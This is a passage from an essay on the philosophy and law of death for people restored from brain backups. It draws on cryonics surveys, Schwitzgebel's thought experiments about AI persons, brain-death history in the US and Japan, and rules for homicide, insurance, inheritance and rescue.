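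All of these estimates are too high to ignore, but they are too uncertain to base a definition of death on. A quarter is roughly the chance that the actress lost in *Chaplin v Hicks*. She needed only to impress a contest judge, but a frozen patient with an intact brain still needs a company that lasts, a method of revival and somebody willing to pay for it. The practitioners put the chance of the storage organisation failing at 33%.

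Approval by a medical regulator could change the legal position, since both American and English law refer to accepted medical practice. McKenzie and colleagues asked when a body such as the US Food and Drug Administration would first approve a preservation procedure based on indirect evidence, such as images of intact connections. Eight of the 22 respondents did not know. Among the rest, the most common answer was between 2060 and 2100, chosen by five, and two said never.

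### Why accidents are the hardest case

The estimates above that assume ideal conditions rarely apply to accident victims, because those conditions require a patient to die in bed, at the expected time, with a team in the next room.

McKenzie and colleagues asked how long after the heart stops it would become impossible to trace at least 95% of a brain's synapses to the neurons they belong to, even with advanced future imaging. Most respondents gave times from 3–6 hours to 2–5 days for a 50% chance that tracing would be impossible, and from 1–2 days to 5–10 days for near certainty. These estimates assume that someone starts cooling the head within minutes. The 95% threshold is arbitrary, since nobody knows how many connections a person could lose and still be recoverable. The time available for good preservation is probably shorter, because blood vessels may stop carrying chemicals into the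 brain before its structure breaks down.

A cyclist who is hit by a car on a country road at eleven at night and found at six the next morning has gone seven hours without any cooling. If her head struck the road, the impact destroyed some of her brain's structure at once, and no cryonics team could have prevented that.

In England, doctors must report a violent or unexplained death to the coroner, who may then hold the body until the inquiry no longer needs it. If the coroner orders an autopsy, the family can't stop it. The law lets families appeal only if they want an autopsy and have been refused one. Mullock and Romanis consider an argument based on the human right to private and family life, but think it would be weak against the need to investigate. The brain would also keep decaying while lawyers argued the case. To find out how the cyclist died, a pathologist may have to open her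 skull and cut into her brain.

The practitioners estimated a 34% chance that late discovery alone would destroy the necessary information, 27% for brain damage before death, and 25% for a death investigation. Multiplying these figures would be a mistake because the risks are related. They are also averages across members, many of whom will die slowly of an illness, so the risks must be considerably higher for a cyclist hit at night. Baker's friends and her cryonics company were arguing over her, but she had died alone outdoors, and her brain may have been past saving before the volunteer set out.

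Deaths that lead to criminal trials are among the least likely to be reversible by preservation. To convict a driver of killing a cyclist, for example, a prosecutor may need an autopsy to prove how the cyclist died, and the autopsy could destroy any remaining chance of reviving her.

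## Accidental death when a backup exists

A crash, a night by the roadside or an autopsy could ruin a brain but would not harm a backup on a computer elsewhere. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines two new neighbours, Shriya and Alaleh, conscious AI persons with humanlike emotions. Each has an expensive backup once a year. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later Shriya-2 arrives in a new robot body, restored from a backup made five months earlier. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Alaleh tells her what she has missed, and she has to retake her knitting course.

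Schwitzgebel compares Shriya to a video-game character who goes back to a save point, and thinks what happened to her deserves a different word from "death". But he also thinks there is something to mourn, because losing five months is not trivial. The older the backup, the more the accident resembles death. If Shriya's last backup dated from when she was five, the restored child would probably grow into a very different person.

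Shriya-2 keeps Shriya's possessions, but he is more tentative about her responsibilities. Suppose Shriya promised in July to lecture in China, and Shriya-2 dreads going. He thinks she should perhaps go if the backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if she is now a child. He leaves open whether she should go to prison for a crime Shriya committed in July. Shriya-2 could argue in her defence that if technicians had run the March backup immediately in a second body, nobody would blame that second Shriya for what the first one did in July, and that the only difference in her case is that they ran it later.

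Schwitzgebel also imagines a fire in which firefighters can save either two ordinary humans or Shriya and Alaleh, who have seven-month-old backups. He thinks they should probably save the humans, but he does not say what they should do if the backups were ten years old. A later post, *New in Draft*, calls the general problem a "Death Dilemma". People could either keep a sharp line between life and death and accept that death loses much of its moral importance, or preserve death's moral importance and treat death as a matter of degree.

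### From Shriya to a human cyclist

Most of these puzzles would also arise for a human being with a backup. The cyclist hit by a car at night could wake with no memory of the previous months. She might not remember a promise she had made, and her husband might have to tell her about the summer. Making the backup would require a harmless brain scan, unless she was already an upload.

Some parts of the case depend on Shriya being an AI. Schwitzgebel assumes that her backup is precise, whereas a scan of a living brain might miss a lot. Olson's argument that people are animals doesn't apply to Shriya, who was never an animal, but it would apply to a biological cyclist who woke up in a computer. Weber's requirement of an unbroken process is a problem for the biological cyclist and also for Shriya, whose original processors are in pieces.

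The fire is harder to interpret because many people would doubt that Shriya is a person. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Full Rights Dilemma*, argues that this doubt creates a dilemma. People who treat such an AI as a person may sacrifice human interests for something that has no interests worth the sacrifice, and people who don't may gravely wrong it. A better test of what difference the backup makes is a fire in which everyone in the house is human and only some have backups.

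But a restored human might face the same doubt. A JURIST commentary (2021) on the television comedy *Upload* discusses how courts could deny legal personhood to uploaded minds even if they were as conscious and capable as living humans. The cyclist could then come home to her family with no legal right to own the house.

### Death, injury or something in between

There are at least three ways to treat the cyclist's accident. The strictest is to call it an ordinary death and regard the woman who wakes up as somebody new. This fits both the view that people are organisms and the view that surviving requires an unbroken process.

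Another option is to call it an injury in which she loses some memories and a body. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Destroying a robot is like destroying a rowboat*, written after vandals wrecked a hitchhiking robot, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that even if robots someday have humanlike rights, destroying one will be "just vandalism", because somebody can install the backup and insurance can cover the cost. He would call it murder to destroy the robot and wipe all its backups. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) writes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that deleting one copy of an emulated mind "seems at worst like property damage" if other copies exist.

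Neither Volokh nor Aaronson was writing about a biological human. Volokh contrasts robots with humans, whose consciousness ends with their bodies, and Aaronson's theory includes the conjecture that nobody could ever make a true backup of a living brain. Even for the destruction of a robot with humanlike rights, "vandalism" seems too weak a word, because a person who loses five months of her life has lost something that the owner of a smashed rowboat has not.

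Someone who believes in uploading can still call the accident a death rather than an injury. McKenzie and colleagues note that some supporters of emulation think any branch immediately becomes a distinct person, whose ending would be a death. On that view, a woman who lives for five months after her scan has become someone whom the backup can't bring back. In *The Age of Em*, however, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects that emulated people would often make a copy of themselves to do a short task and then end it. He thinks they would see this "not as 'death'" but as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. His example differs from the accident because the cyclist did not choose to forget anything.

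The remaining option is to treat the accident as a graded loss, worse the older the backup is. *New in Draft* suggests that the accuracy of the backup might matter too, and that perhaps the loss depends entirely on how different the dead person was from her replacement. But Schwitzgebel also considers whether a separate life matters in itself. Two duplicates might live apart for twenty years and stay almost exactly alike, yet a man married to one of them would love her in particular and would lose her if she died.

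No court has dealt with a restored person, so the table and the legal applications after it are inferences from current rules.

| | Ordinary death | Injury | Graded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careless driver | May be guilty of homicide | May be guilty of causing injury | Commits a worse offence the older the backup |
| Compensation | Goes to her family | Goes to the restored cyclist | Goes to both, in shares that depend on the backup's age |
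| Life insurance | Pays in full | Pays nothing, or pays for the restoration | Pays a share |
| Inheritance | Her heirs take the estate | She keeps her property | She keeps it unless the backup is very old |
| Marriage | Ends | Continues | Continues, with an easy way out if the backup is old |
| Rescue | She has the same priority as anyone else | People without backups come first | Her priority rises with the backup's age |

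### How much the cyclist loses

Suppose that the cyclist had 40 years left to live and that her backup is five months old. Let *p* be the probability that restoration is survival. If it is not, she loses 40 years, and if it is, she loses five months, or 5/12 of a year. Her expected loss in years is therefore:

(1 − *p*) × 40 + *p* × 5/12

This formula, which Schwitzgebel does not propose, is a rough way of combining doubt about identity with the age of the backup. It assumes that a month she has lived and forgotten is worth as much as a month still to come. She loses about 26 years if *p* is 0.35 and about 4.4 years if *p* is 0.9. About 35% of philosophers think the teletransporter's traveller survives, but that share is not the probability that they are right.

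Nearly all of the loss comes from the chance that she has died, which accounts for 4 of the 4.4 years even when *p* is 0.9. The missing months become the larger part only when *p* is above about 0.99. So anyone who treats the accident as mainly a loss of memories has to be almost certain that she survives, and philosophers are divided on that question.

It also follows that backing up more often would help only a little. Hanson thinks emulated people could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. If the cyclist did this, her expected loss at *p* = 0.9 would fall only from 4.4 years to 4. A ten-year-old backup would make more difference, at least if *p* is high. It would triple the loss to 13 years at *p* = 0.9, but raise it only from 26 to 29.5 years at *p* = 0.35.

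The risk is also unusual because the outcome is the same for everybody. If restoration isn't survival for the cyclist, it presumably isn't survival for anyone restored in the same way. Suppose that *p* is 0.9 and 1,000 people have accidents like hers. There is a 90% chance that all of them survive and a 10% chance that none do, so it would be wrong to expect about 900 survivors and 100 deaths. No one could find out afterwards whether they had survived.

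People who think that survival comes in degrees would read *p* differently. Parfit would deny that there is a hidden fact about whether the cyclist survived, so for him *p* could be the share of what matters that restoration preserves, rather than the probability that she survived. At 0.9, every restored person would keep nine-tenths of what matters, and nobody would run a 10% risk of losing everything. The formula gives the same result, but a cautious person might refuse a one-in-ten chance of death and still accept the certain loss of a tenth, as people more or less accept the changes that come with age. On this reading, *p* also depends on the backup's age, because an older backup preserves fewer of the cyclist's memories and plans. The formula would then count some of the lost time twice, unless *p* covered only the other effects of restoration.

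### The driver

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, defines criminal homicide as causing "the death of another human being" purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. It defines a human being as "a person who has been born and is alive". The Legal Geeks' *Is it really murder if the victim lives on in a digital form* (2018) applies these definitions to the television series *Altered Carbon*, in which each person's mind is stored in a small device that can be moved to a new body. It concludes that the Code would probably not cover someone who destroyed only the body, unless legislators amended the Code.

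That conclusion fits the series better than the cyclist's case. The device in the series records the person's mind until the body dies, while the cyclist's backup records her mind as it was five months earlier. Her heart and brain have stopped, and by current medical standards doctors would declare her dead. A prosecutor could probably charge the driver in the usual way, and the driver's lawyer would have to persuade the court that the woman who came home a week later was the same person as the victim.

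If legislators treated the accident as an injury, the driver would be charged with injuring the victim if her restoration worked and with killing her if it failed. A driver's charge already depends on whether surgeons can save the victim, but a restoration could take much longer than an operation and might depend on whether the victim had paid her storage bill.

Hughes's *The Future of Death* describes a novel by James Halperin in which deliberately thawing a frozen person becomes a more serious crime as the chance of reviving the victim improves. A similarly graded offence of killing someone with a backup would instead become less serious as restoration became more reliable. A legislature might accept this for careless drivers but would have good reason to reject it for deliberate killers. An attacker who expected a lighter sentence for killing people with recent backups might feel freer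 to attack them, and they would be just as frightened and hurt as other victims.

The care that drivers must take should hardly change under any of the three treatments, because a driver can't see which cyclists have backups. But a mining company that knew all its workers had backups might argue that it could reasonably spend less on roof supports, and it might then prefer to hire people with backups for its most dangerous jobs.

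### Money, property and marriage

If the accident counts as an ordinary death, the restored cyclist would have difficulty claiming compensation, because she is a new person whom the car never hit and who would not exist without the crash. Her family could claim for the loss of the dead woman, but they would then have both the money and a woman living with them who had her memories and perhaps did her job. If the accident counts as an injury, the cyclist could claim for the new body, the lost months and any retraining. Her husband, the only one who remembered their summer together, would probably get very little.

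Life insurers could avoid much of this difficulty, because they need to know only how often restoration happens and what it costs, not whether it is survival. An insurer could cover only deaths with no restoration within a year, and sell separate cover for the price of a new body. Insurers would want a rule like this because, if a policy paid in full despite a restoration, people who trusted their backups would be tempted to die for the money. A father with a five-month-old backup, for example, could expect his family to receive the payout and himself to be restored with only those five months lost.

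Inheritance is simple if restoration takes a week, as it does for Shriya, but more difficult if the backup sits in storage for years while the heirs sell the house. English law on missing people is a useful guide. Under the *Presumption of Death Act 2013*, a court's declaration that a missing person is dead is conclusive for all purposes, including property and marriage. If the person reappears, a court can change the declaration. The change does not automatically undo the transfer of property, but the court must make any further orders about the property that it considers reasonable. The change does not revive the marriage either, which protects a spouse who has married someone else.

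Similar rules would suit late restorations, but they don't cover debts or promises of personal work. If Shriya-2 keeps what Shriya earned between March and August, it seems fair that she should also repay what Shriya borrowed, at least up to the value of the estate. An executor already pays a dead person's debts from their property, so this rule would work whether or not Shriya-2 is the same person as Shriya. A promise to give lectures is different, because only Shriya-2 can keep it.

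The other gap is how to divide property among copies. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, asks whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property and, if so, whether inactive backups should get shares too. It would be odd to give a share to a file that isn't running, although somebody has to pay to store it. A simpler rule would give a backup no claim while the original is alive. Someone who deliberately ran a backup before the original died would have to provide for the second person.

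Grading helps least with marriage, because a marriage can't be half over. If the accident counts as an injury, the marriage continues, as it does when a husband or wife has amnesia. That works well for a couple who have been together for twenty years. But the cyclist might have married in June, after a March backup, and wake up legally bound to a man she doesn't remember meeting. Or she might have divorced in June and wake up expecting to go home to her husband. The law could keep her marital status as it was on the day of the crash and let either spouse end a marriage that only one of them remembers.

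### Crimes the restored person doesn't remember

A reader commenting on the Substack version of *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* argues that Shriya-2 has to be punishable for Shriya's crime in July. Otherwise Shriya could have a backup made, rob a bank, end her life and let Shriya-2 start again with a clean record. If there were several copies, the reader suggests, courts could divide the punishment among them.

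This is a good reason for taking away the money. It is a weaker reason for prison, because the threat deters only criminals who care what happens to the person restored from their backup. Even when it deters them, that does not show that the restored person deserves to be punished. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that closely related copies of an AI might share some rights and responsibilities, since people are already held responsible for what they did at an earlier stage of life. But Shriya-2 comes from a stage before the crime. One compromise would be to ask when Shriya decided to commit the robbery. If she was already planning it in February, Shriya-2 remembers the plan and may still approve of it. If the idea first came to her in June, Shriya-2 has no memory of planning it, though she might have done the same.

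### Whom to rescue

Bostrom and Shulman regard emulation as a possible form of survival. They also hold that two beings can have equal moral status without always having an equal claim to treatment. A doctor might give a scarce treatment to the younger of two patients because that patient has more to gain. Firefighters could rescue the person without a backup first for the same reason.

Suppose that everyone in a burning house has 40 years left to live. If *p* is 0.9, the formula implies that nine people with five-month-old backups stand to lose about 39 years between them and one person without a backup stands to lose 40, so firefighters should save the one and leave the nine. If *p* is 0.35, they should save two people with backups over one without. Few fire services would want to rely on a guess about *p* when a mistake could mean leaving nine people to die. Firefighters would also have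 no time to look up anyone's backup.

Schwitzgebel also objects that if people who can't be replaced always come first, those with backups don't have fully equal rights. He makes the point about healthcare for AI persons, but it would apply to humans too. Such a priority would also give people a reason to hide their backups. A modest rule would be to ignore backups in emergencies and consider them only when there is time to check, as when a hospital allocates a scarce organ.

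### What to spend on safety

Governments already use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on preventing a death. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million. That figure would follow if 100,000 people were each willing to pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death.

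Suppose a crash barrier would prevent one fatal accident, and officials value it by multiplying the $14.2 million by the fraction of 40 years that the victim would otherwise lose. If the victim has no backup, the barrier is worth up to $14.2 million. With the cyclist's backup, it is worth about $9.3 million if *p* is 0.35 and about $1.6 million if *p* is 0.9. If restoration is certain to be survival, the barrier is worth only about $150,000, plus the price of a new body.

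American agencies would probably resist this calculation, because they avoid valuing lives by the years left in them. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had valued a child's life at twice an adult's, and went back to one figure for all ages. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes economists who say that agencies have avoided lower values for older people since an outcry in 2003 over the Environmental Protection Agency's "senior discount". A discount for backups is different, because it reflects a chance that the victim has not died at all, but its size would still depend on an official's opinion about personal identity.

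The discount might also appear without any official choosing it, because the figure depends on what people will pay to avoid risk, and cyclists who trusted their backups would pay less. At first the effect would be small, since most of the road users the barrier protects would have no backup. If one road user in ten had a backup like the cyclist's and *p* were 0.9, the average value of preventing a fatal accident would fall from $14.2 million to about $12.9 million.

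### Whether people would take more risks

Schwitzgebel suggests that Shriya may have been so willing to parachute because she had a backup. If a jump carries a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, it shortens the expected life of someone with 40 years left and no backup by about three and a half hours. With a five-month-old backup, the expected loss is about 23 minutes if *p* is 0.9, and about two minutes for someone who is certain that restoration is survival. People do not usually make such calculations, but those who felt sure of coming back would probably be less careful than before.

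People with backups would still have reasons to avoid risks. Accidents can hurt, a new body costs money, and many people survive accidents with lasting injuries. Parachutists mostly endanger themselves, but a reckless driver with a backup could kill a child who had none. That is a strong reason to keep speed limits and penalties as they are, even in a society where nearly everyone believed in restoration.

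Schwitzgebel also imagines that Shriya-2 becomes severely depressed and ends her life in the hope that a Shriya-3, restored from a time before the depression, will be happier. He asks whether this is suicide. Anyone unsure that restoration is survival would be risking death to escape an illness that doctors might be able to treat. Backup companies would therefore need a rule against restoring people on terms that encourage such deaths, and a duty to get help for anyone considering one.

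### When the backup fails, or nobody runs it

The formula so far assumes that somebody successfully runs the backup. If the chance of this is *r*, then *r* × *p* replaces *p* throughout. With *r* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.9, the cyclist's expected loss rises from 4.4 years to about 11.5. For an optimist, a reliable storage company may therefore matter more than a recent scan.

Schwitzgebel says that a villain who deletes Shriya's backup has surely wronged her, even if she never needs it and never finds out, but he is unsure how serious the wrong is. The formula gives a rough answer. If she has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal accident before her next backup, and the deleted backup would certainly have worked, then at *p* = 0.9 the deletion shortens her expected life by about 13 days. It therefore resembles reckless endangerment more than killing. If the villain deletes her last backup after she has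 died in an accident, he takes away her only chance of coming back.

Carelessness could have the same effect. Suppose a driver hits the cyclist on Monday and a technician accidentally wipes her backup on Tuesday. If she would have survived by being restored from the backup, it took both mistakes to end her life. Otherwise the driver alone killed her, and the technician destroyed a file. In either case, a court could hold the driver responsible because he created the danger, and let his insurer recover part of the cost from the storage company.

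Some people would refuse restoration. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's blog asks when the police could override a "Do Not Restore" order, for example to question a murder victim. A victim restored from a five-month-old backup could not describe her murder, though she might know who had been threatening her. Hughes recommends that people who plan to be frozen leave instructions about whether they want to be revived even if they would lose too much memory and personality to still be the same person. He thinks there would be a strong case for treating the revived person as a successor or relative of the person who died. People with very old backups would have reason to leave similar instructions.

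A victim's refusal to be restored should not help the driver's defence. In an English case from 1975, a woman died after a man stabbed her and she refused a blood transfusion because she was a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter because people who use violence must take their victims as they find them, including their religious beliefs. By the same reasoning, a killer could not defend himself by saying that his victim had rejected restoration or couldn't afford it.

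Schwitzgebel imagines a Shriya who can't pay for a backup for ten years, and asks whether the public should subsidise storage. The value of a statistical life gives a rough idea of what a subsidy might be worth. Suppose a person has a 1-in-2,000 chance of a fatal accident each year and 40 years left to live. A reliable backup like the cyclist's would then be worth about $6,300 a year if *p* is 0.9, and about $2,500 if *p* is 0.35. Without a subsidy, rich people would have a second chance as well as safer lives, while poor people would have neither.

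A backup might also remain in storage because nobody wants to run it. In Cato Unbound's *Don't Let the Robots Distract You*, the economist David Friedman asks, without answering, whether shutting down an AI person is murder if the computer's owner saves the program first, and whether it is murder if he then never runs it again. The cyclist's heirs might face a similar choice, since they would lose a house if she came back and pay a monthly storage bill until she did. A court could not leave the choice to them, or wait indefinitely to decide what the driver had done. It would need an independent person to order the restoration and a date after which everyone would treat her as dead.

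## How belief about survival could become law

If a court had to decide whether the cyclist died, philosophers would be little help because they disagree. Judges and legislators would probably rely on what most people believed. Many more people could come to believe in survival without anyone learning anything new about personal identity. Meeting restored friends who said they were still here might be enough to persuade them.

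### What a restored person's word is worth

Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Statisticians call the ratio of these two chances the likelihood ratio. Suppose that Dave's upload wakes after a destructive scan and says "I'm still here". Then:

odds of survival after hearing this = odds before × (chance of the statement if Dave survived ÷ chance of the statement if he died)

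If the scan was accurate, the upload would almost certainly say this whether or not Dave survived. Its answer depends on the memories and habits that the scan copied, and both sides agree that it copied them. If the chance of hearing this answer is 99% either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Someone who thought Dave had a 35% chance of surviving should still think so after talking to the upload. Interviewing a thousand uploads wouldn't change the odds either, because each interview would multiply them by 1.

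The conversation is still good evidence about other things. An upload that couldn't name Dave's children would show that the scan had gone wrong. A fluent upload would also count against the theory that a soul does a person's remembering, because on that theory, the machine should be blank or confused. But Olson, Weber and people who believe in a soul that has no effect on speech can all expect a fluent upload, so nothing it says could count against their views.

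Uploaded friends might convince most people that a person can survive uploading, as Chalmers predicts. He thinks the belief that gradual uploading kills will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". He also thinks that doubting whether partly uploaded friends are conscious will seem like supposing that people of another ethnicity or gender lack consciousness.

He is probably right about the social pressure. A woman who doubts that her uploaded brother survived has to believe, whenever the upload calls, that her brother is dead and that the caller is mistaken about who he is. Many people would find this too cruel to keep believing. But the comparison with prejudice fits doubts about consciousness better than doubts about identity. She could accept that the caller is conscious, enjoy his company and support his right to vote, and still think that her brother died in the scan. Doubt might also last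 longer after a destructive scan than after gradual replacement, because the family would know that technicians had sliced his brain.

Uploads would also be unrepresentative of the population. People who expect to survive a scan are more likely to choose one, and their uploads would keep that opinion. Suppose that in a town of 1,000, 350 people expect to survive uploading, 400 expect to die and 250 are unsure. If 20% of those who expect to survive, 1% of those who expect to die and 4% of the unsure choose to upload, the town will have 84 uploads, 70 of whom (83%) expected to survive. A journalist who interviewed the uploads would find that a large majority believed in survival, although only 35% of the town did before the scans.

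If destructive uploading kills people, the deaths will be harder to notice than those in a shipwreck, because nobody will seem to be missing. The four doubters in the town may have agreed to a scan only because they were dying anyway. If their doubts were right, they are dead and can't say so. Their uploads might express the same doubts, but some would probably change their minds, because waking as an upload would feel just like having survived.

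### What happened with brain death

The law of death has already changed once in living memory, when doctors began declaring people dead while their hearts were still beating. That change is a test of how much public belief matters.

In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by Henry Beecher published a report whose main purpose, according to *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies*, was "to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death". *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) explains that the committee's reasons were mainly practical. Comatose patients on ventilators burdened their families and cost hospitals money, and doctors had no accepted way to withdraw treatment while these patients counted as living. Declaring them dead allowed doctors to withdraw treatment and surgeons to take organs that still had a blood supply.

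That May, surgeons in Virginia took the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage in a fall. He had been in hospital for about twenty hours, and his family had not consented. The family sued for wrongful death, but the doctors won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead because of the state of his brain. By then Kansas had passed the first American statute to recognise brain death, at the request of a university transplant programme. The statute's drafter wanted to protect doctors from the courts. Beecher opposed such statutes because he thought medicine was changing too quickly for them.

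In the United States, doctors acted first, and courts and legislatures followed. Public belief mainly limited how far the law changed. Some philosophers wanted to count permanently unconscious patients as dead even if they could still breathe. Hughes writes that the requirement that the whole brain have failed prevailed partly because people saw it as the most radical change the public would tolerate.

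Many Americans now accept brain death without clearly understanding it. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* describes a 2004 survey of 1,351 people in Ohio, in which 86.2% regarded a brain-dead patient as dead. But 57.2% said the same of a patient in a coma, who is legally alive.

In Japan the public had much more influence. *Reconsidering Brain Death* (Morioka, 2001) traces the dispute over brain death to the country's first heart transplant, also in 1968. Critics accused the surgeon, Juro Wada, of illegal experimentation and of misjudging whether the donor was dead, and heart transplants became taboo for years. In 1985 a government committee published medical tests for brain death but said that the concept of human death depended on a consensus of the Japanese people, which did not exist. One journalist objected in a bestseller that families could not see a warm, moist body as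 a corpse, and another argued that some inner consciousness might continue undetected.

In 1997 legislators considered two rival bills, one that defined brain death as death and another that considered brain-dead patients alive but still allowed them to donate organs. They passed a compromise under which a brain-dead patient was legally dead if they had agreed to this on a donor card and their family did not object. A patient without a card was legally alive until the heart stopped.

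Unusual beliefs do not fully explain the law. According to Morioka, polls over more than fifteen years found that 40 to 50% of Japanese people accepted brain death as death and 20 to 40% did not. Kato (2013), in *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death*, says that this level of support was not very different from other countries'. He adds that distrust of doctors after the Wada case contributed to the resistance. The committee's appeal to consensus probably mattered too, because it gave a large minority a reason to think that the law should wait until they agreed.

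A 2009 revision allowed families to donate a patient's organs if the patient had left no instructions. Scholars disagree about how this affected the definition of death. Aita (2011), in *New Organ Transplant Policies in Japan, Including the Family-Oriented Priority Donation Clause*, argues that the revised law must presuppose that brain death is death, since otherwise taking organs with only the family's consent would be murder. Kato thinks that a stopped heart is still the default test and that brain death applies only to donors. In 2025, doctors judged 6,466 patients to be possibly brain dead, and 144 people donated organs, according to 日本時事新聞's *脳死とされうる6466人、臓器提供は144人 厚労省委員会が11日に提供体制を審議* (2026). On Kato's reading, nearly all the other patients were legally alive until their hearts stopped.

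New Jersey changed its law to accommodate a minority's religious objections. Son and Setta's *Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases* (2018) reports that Governor Thomas Kean vetoed the standard American statute because it made no allowance for such objections. A state commission then argued that the definition of death should draw on science but was ultimately a choice for society. The 1991 law created the religious exemption and forbids insurers to refuse cover to people who use it. Counsel Stack's *New Jersey Statutes* shows the exemption still in force in 2026.

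Few families seem to use the exemption. Son and Setta interviewed 18 hospital chaplains and ethics committee members, and five knew of cases at their own hospitals, about 30 to 36 in five years. The true number is probably higher, because hospitals kept no records and most of the people the researchers contacted did not take part. Still, the exemption can matter a great deal to a family. In 2008 a hospital in Washington, DC, wanted to complete the tests for brain death on Motl Brody, a twelve-year-old with brain cancer. His Orthodox Jewish parents believed that a person is alive while the heart is beating, and they went to court. His heart stopped before the judge ruled. Son and Setta point out that in New Jersey his parents would not have needed to go to court.

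These cases suggest that public belief seldom prompts changes to the law of death, but can delay them, limit them or lead to exceptions.

Belief might influence the law of restoration more than it influenced the law of brain death, because a restored cyclist, unlike a brain-dead patient, could take part in the argument. She could give interviews, sue her insurer and, if the law let her, vote. Transplant surgeons and crowded hospitals also had practical reasons to want a definition of death that let doctors declare it earlier, whereas backup companies, careless drivers and restored people would all want the law to recognise fewer deaths.

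Exceptions would also be harder to live with. Disputes about brain death usually end when the heart stops, because everyone then agrees that the patient is dead. Son and Setta cite a 1998 review that found 175 cases in which the body survived for at least a week after brain death, but only four in which it survived for more than a year. A restored person might live another forty years with a legal status that half the country thought was wrong. Better instruments could also settle some doubts about brain death, such as whether cells deep in the brain are still active, but no instrument could show whether the cyclist had survived.

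### Four possible rules

**Experts could set one definition.** Parent and Turi defend this approach for ordinary deaths. They want the same criteria for everyone and say relatives deserve respect but should not decide alone where life ends. Doctors could certify that the cyclist's brain was beyond repair, and engineers could test the accuracy of her backup, but neither group has any special knowledge of whether restoration is survival. Clinton quotes a similar complaint about brain death from the philosopher Richard Roelofs, who wrote that physicians who ask whether it is really a kind of death are "playing the philosopher's game on the latter's home turf". But Roelofs also thought society could decide to *treat* brain death as death without answering that question. An expert body could likewise recommend how to treat restored people, provided it did not claim to have discovered whether they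 had survived.

The law could follow what most people believe about survival. The Japanese committee of 1985 came close to this rule, although a consensus is more demanding than a majority. A law that few people believe in is hard to enforce, which is a reason to follow the majority. But the majority could change its mind because of testimony that is equally likely whether or not people survive, and so is not evidence either way. If uploads could vote, people who believed in survival might also win by making copies of themselves. Many voters might also misunderstand the question. *Death pluralism* cites a review of 43 studies, with 18,603 participants, which found that people generally did not understand basic biological and legal facts about brain death. Backups would be at least as confusing.

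**Each person's recorded choice.** Morioka defends people's right to choose between brain death and traditional death, because how they understand death is part of how they understand themselves. The philosopher Robert Veatch would also let patients choose any definition "within reason". Hughes describes a similar proposal by Linda Emanuel, an ethicist at the American Medical Association, to let people choose their own point of death anywhere between permanent unconsciousness and the end of breathing. Under a similar rule, someone with a backup could record whether restoration should count as their survival.

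Many people seem willing to support a right to reject a brain death diagnosis that they would not use themselves. Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025), in *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, showed 1,386 Americans a two-minute video about brain death and then described a patient whose family rejected the diagnosis. Of the participants, 41.9% agreed that the hospital should have to continue treatment, but only 24.4% would want it for themselves. When the drafters of the American statute considered such an opt-out, the Catholic Medical Association supported it on grounds of religious freedom, while transplant surgeons and several state hospital associations opposed it.

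A cautious rule could treat the loss of the original as a death and still give the restored person full rights. Hughes's idea of treating some revived people as successors or relatives of the dead comes closest to this, but the cautious rule would cover everyone restored from a backup, however recent the backup.

| Rule | A deliberate killing | The estate | A divided family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' definition | Murder or attempted murder, as the experts have decided | Stays with the restored person or goes to the heirs, as the experts have decided | Everyone must accept the experts' answer |
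| Majority belief | The charge can change when opinion does | Ownership can change when opinion does | The minority must accept the majority's answer |
| Recorded choice | The charge depends on the victim's record | Follows the record | The record overrides the relatives |
| Cautious rule | Always murder | Opens at death, with the restored person as first heir | The law recognises both a death and a new person |

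#### A wrongful killing

Suppose a man shoots a woman dead and a company restores her from a month-old backup. Under the majority rule, the charge could depend on the date of the shooting. Courts do not normally apply a harsher law to an act committed before the law came into force, so a prosecutor might have to prove what most people believed on that date.

Under the recorded-choice rule, the charge would depend on a form that the killer had never seen. The killer would be charged with murder if the victim had written that restoration was not survival, but with attempted murder if the victim had written that it was. Attackers already have to take their victims' religious beliefs as they find them, so this is less strange than it sounds. But people might record whichever answer they thought would best deter an attacker, whatever they believed.

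The cautious rule avoids these problems because the charge is always murder. But the restored woman could attend the trial, and jurors who had heard her speak might refuse to find that she was dead. Such verdicts would bring public belief into the law. A legislature could reduce this risk by creating a separate offence of destroying a person's living brain, with the same maximum sentence as murder. Jurors could then convict without deciding who the woman in court was.

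The cautious rule could be too harsh on careless drivers. A man who shoots someone deserves a severe sentence whether or not the victim survives, but a driver's punishment for a moment's inattention often depends on the harm it causes. If restoration is survival, the driver would be guilty of homicide even though the cyclist survived and lost five months of memories. Judges could allow for that possibility when sentencing.

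#### A disputed estate

Wills are already recorded choices, so the recorded-choice rule fits inheritance well, except when people change their minds. Suppose a man makes a backup in March, when he believes in restoration. In June he loses faith in it, records that he would not survive, and leaves everything to his sons. He dies in August. The restored man remembers only his opinion in March, but the sons have the June document. If the latest record counts, he has no claim to his house because of an opinion he can't remember holding. If the March record counts, people have to pay for another scan to change their minds.

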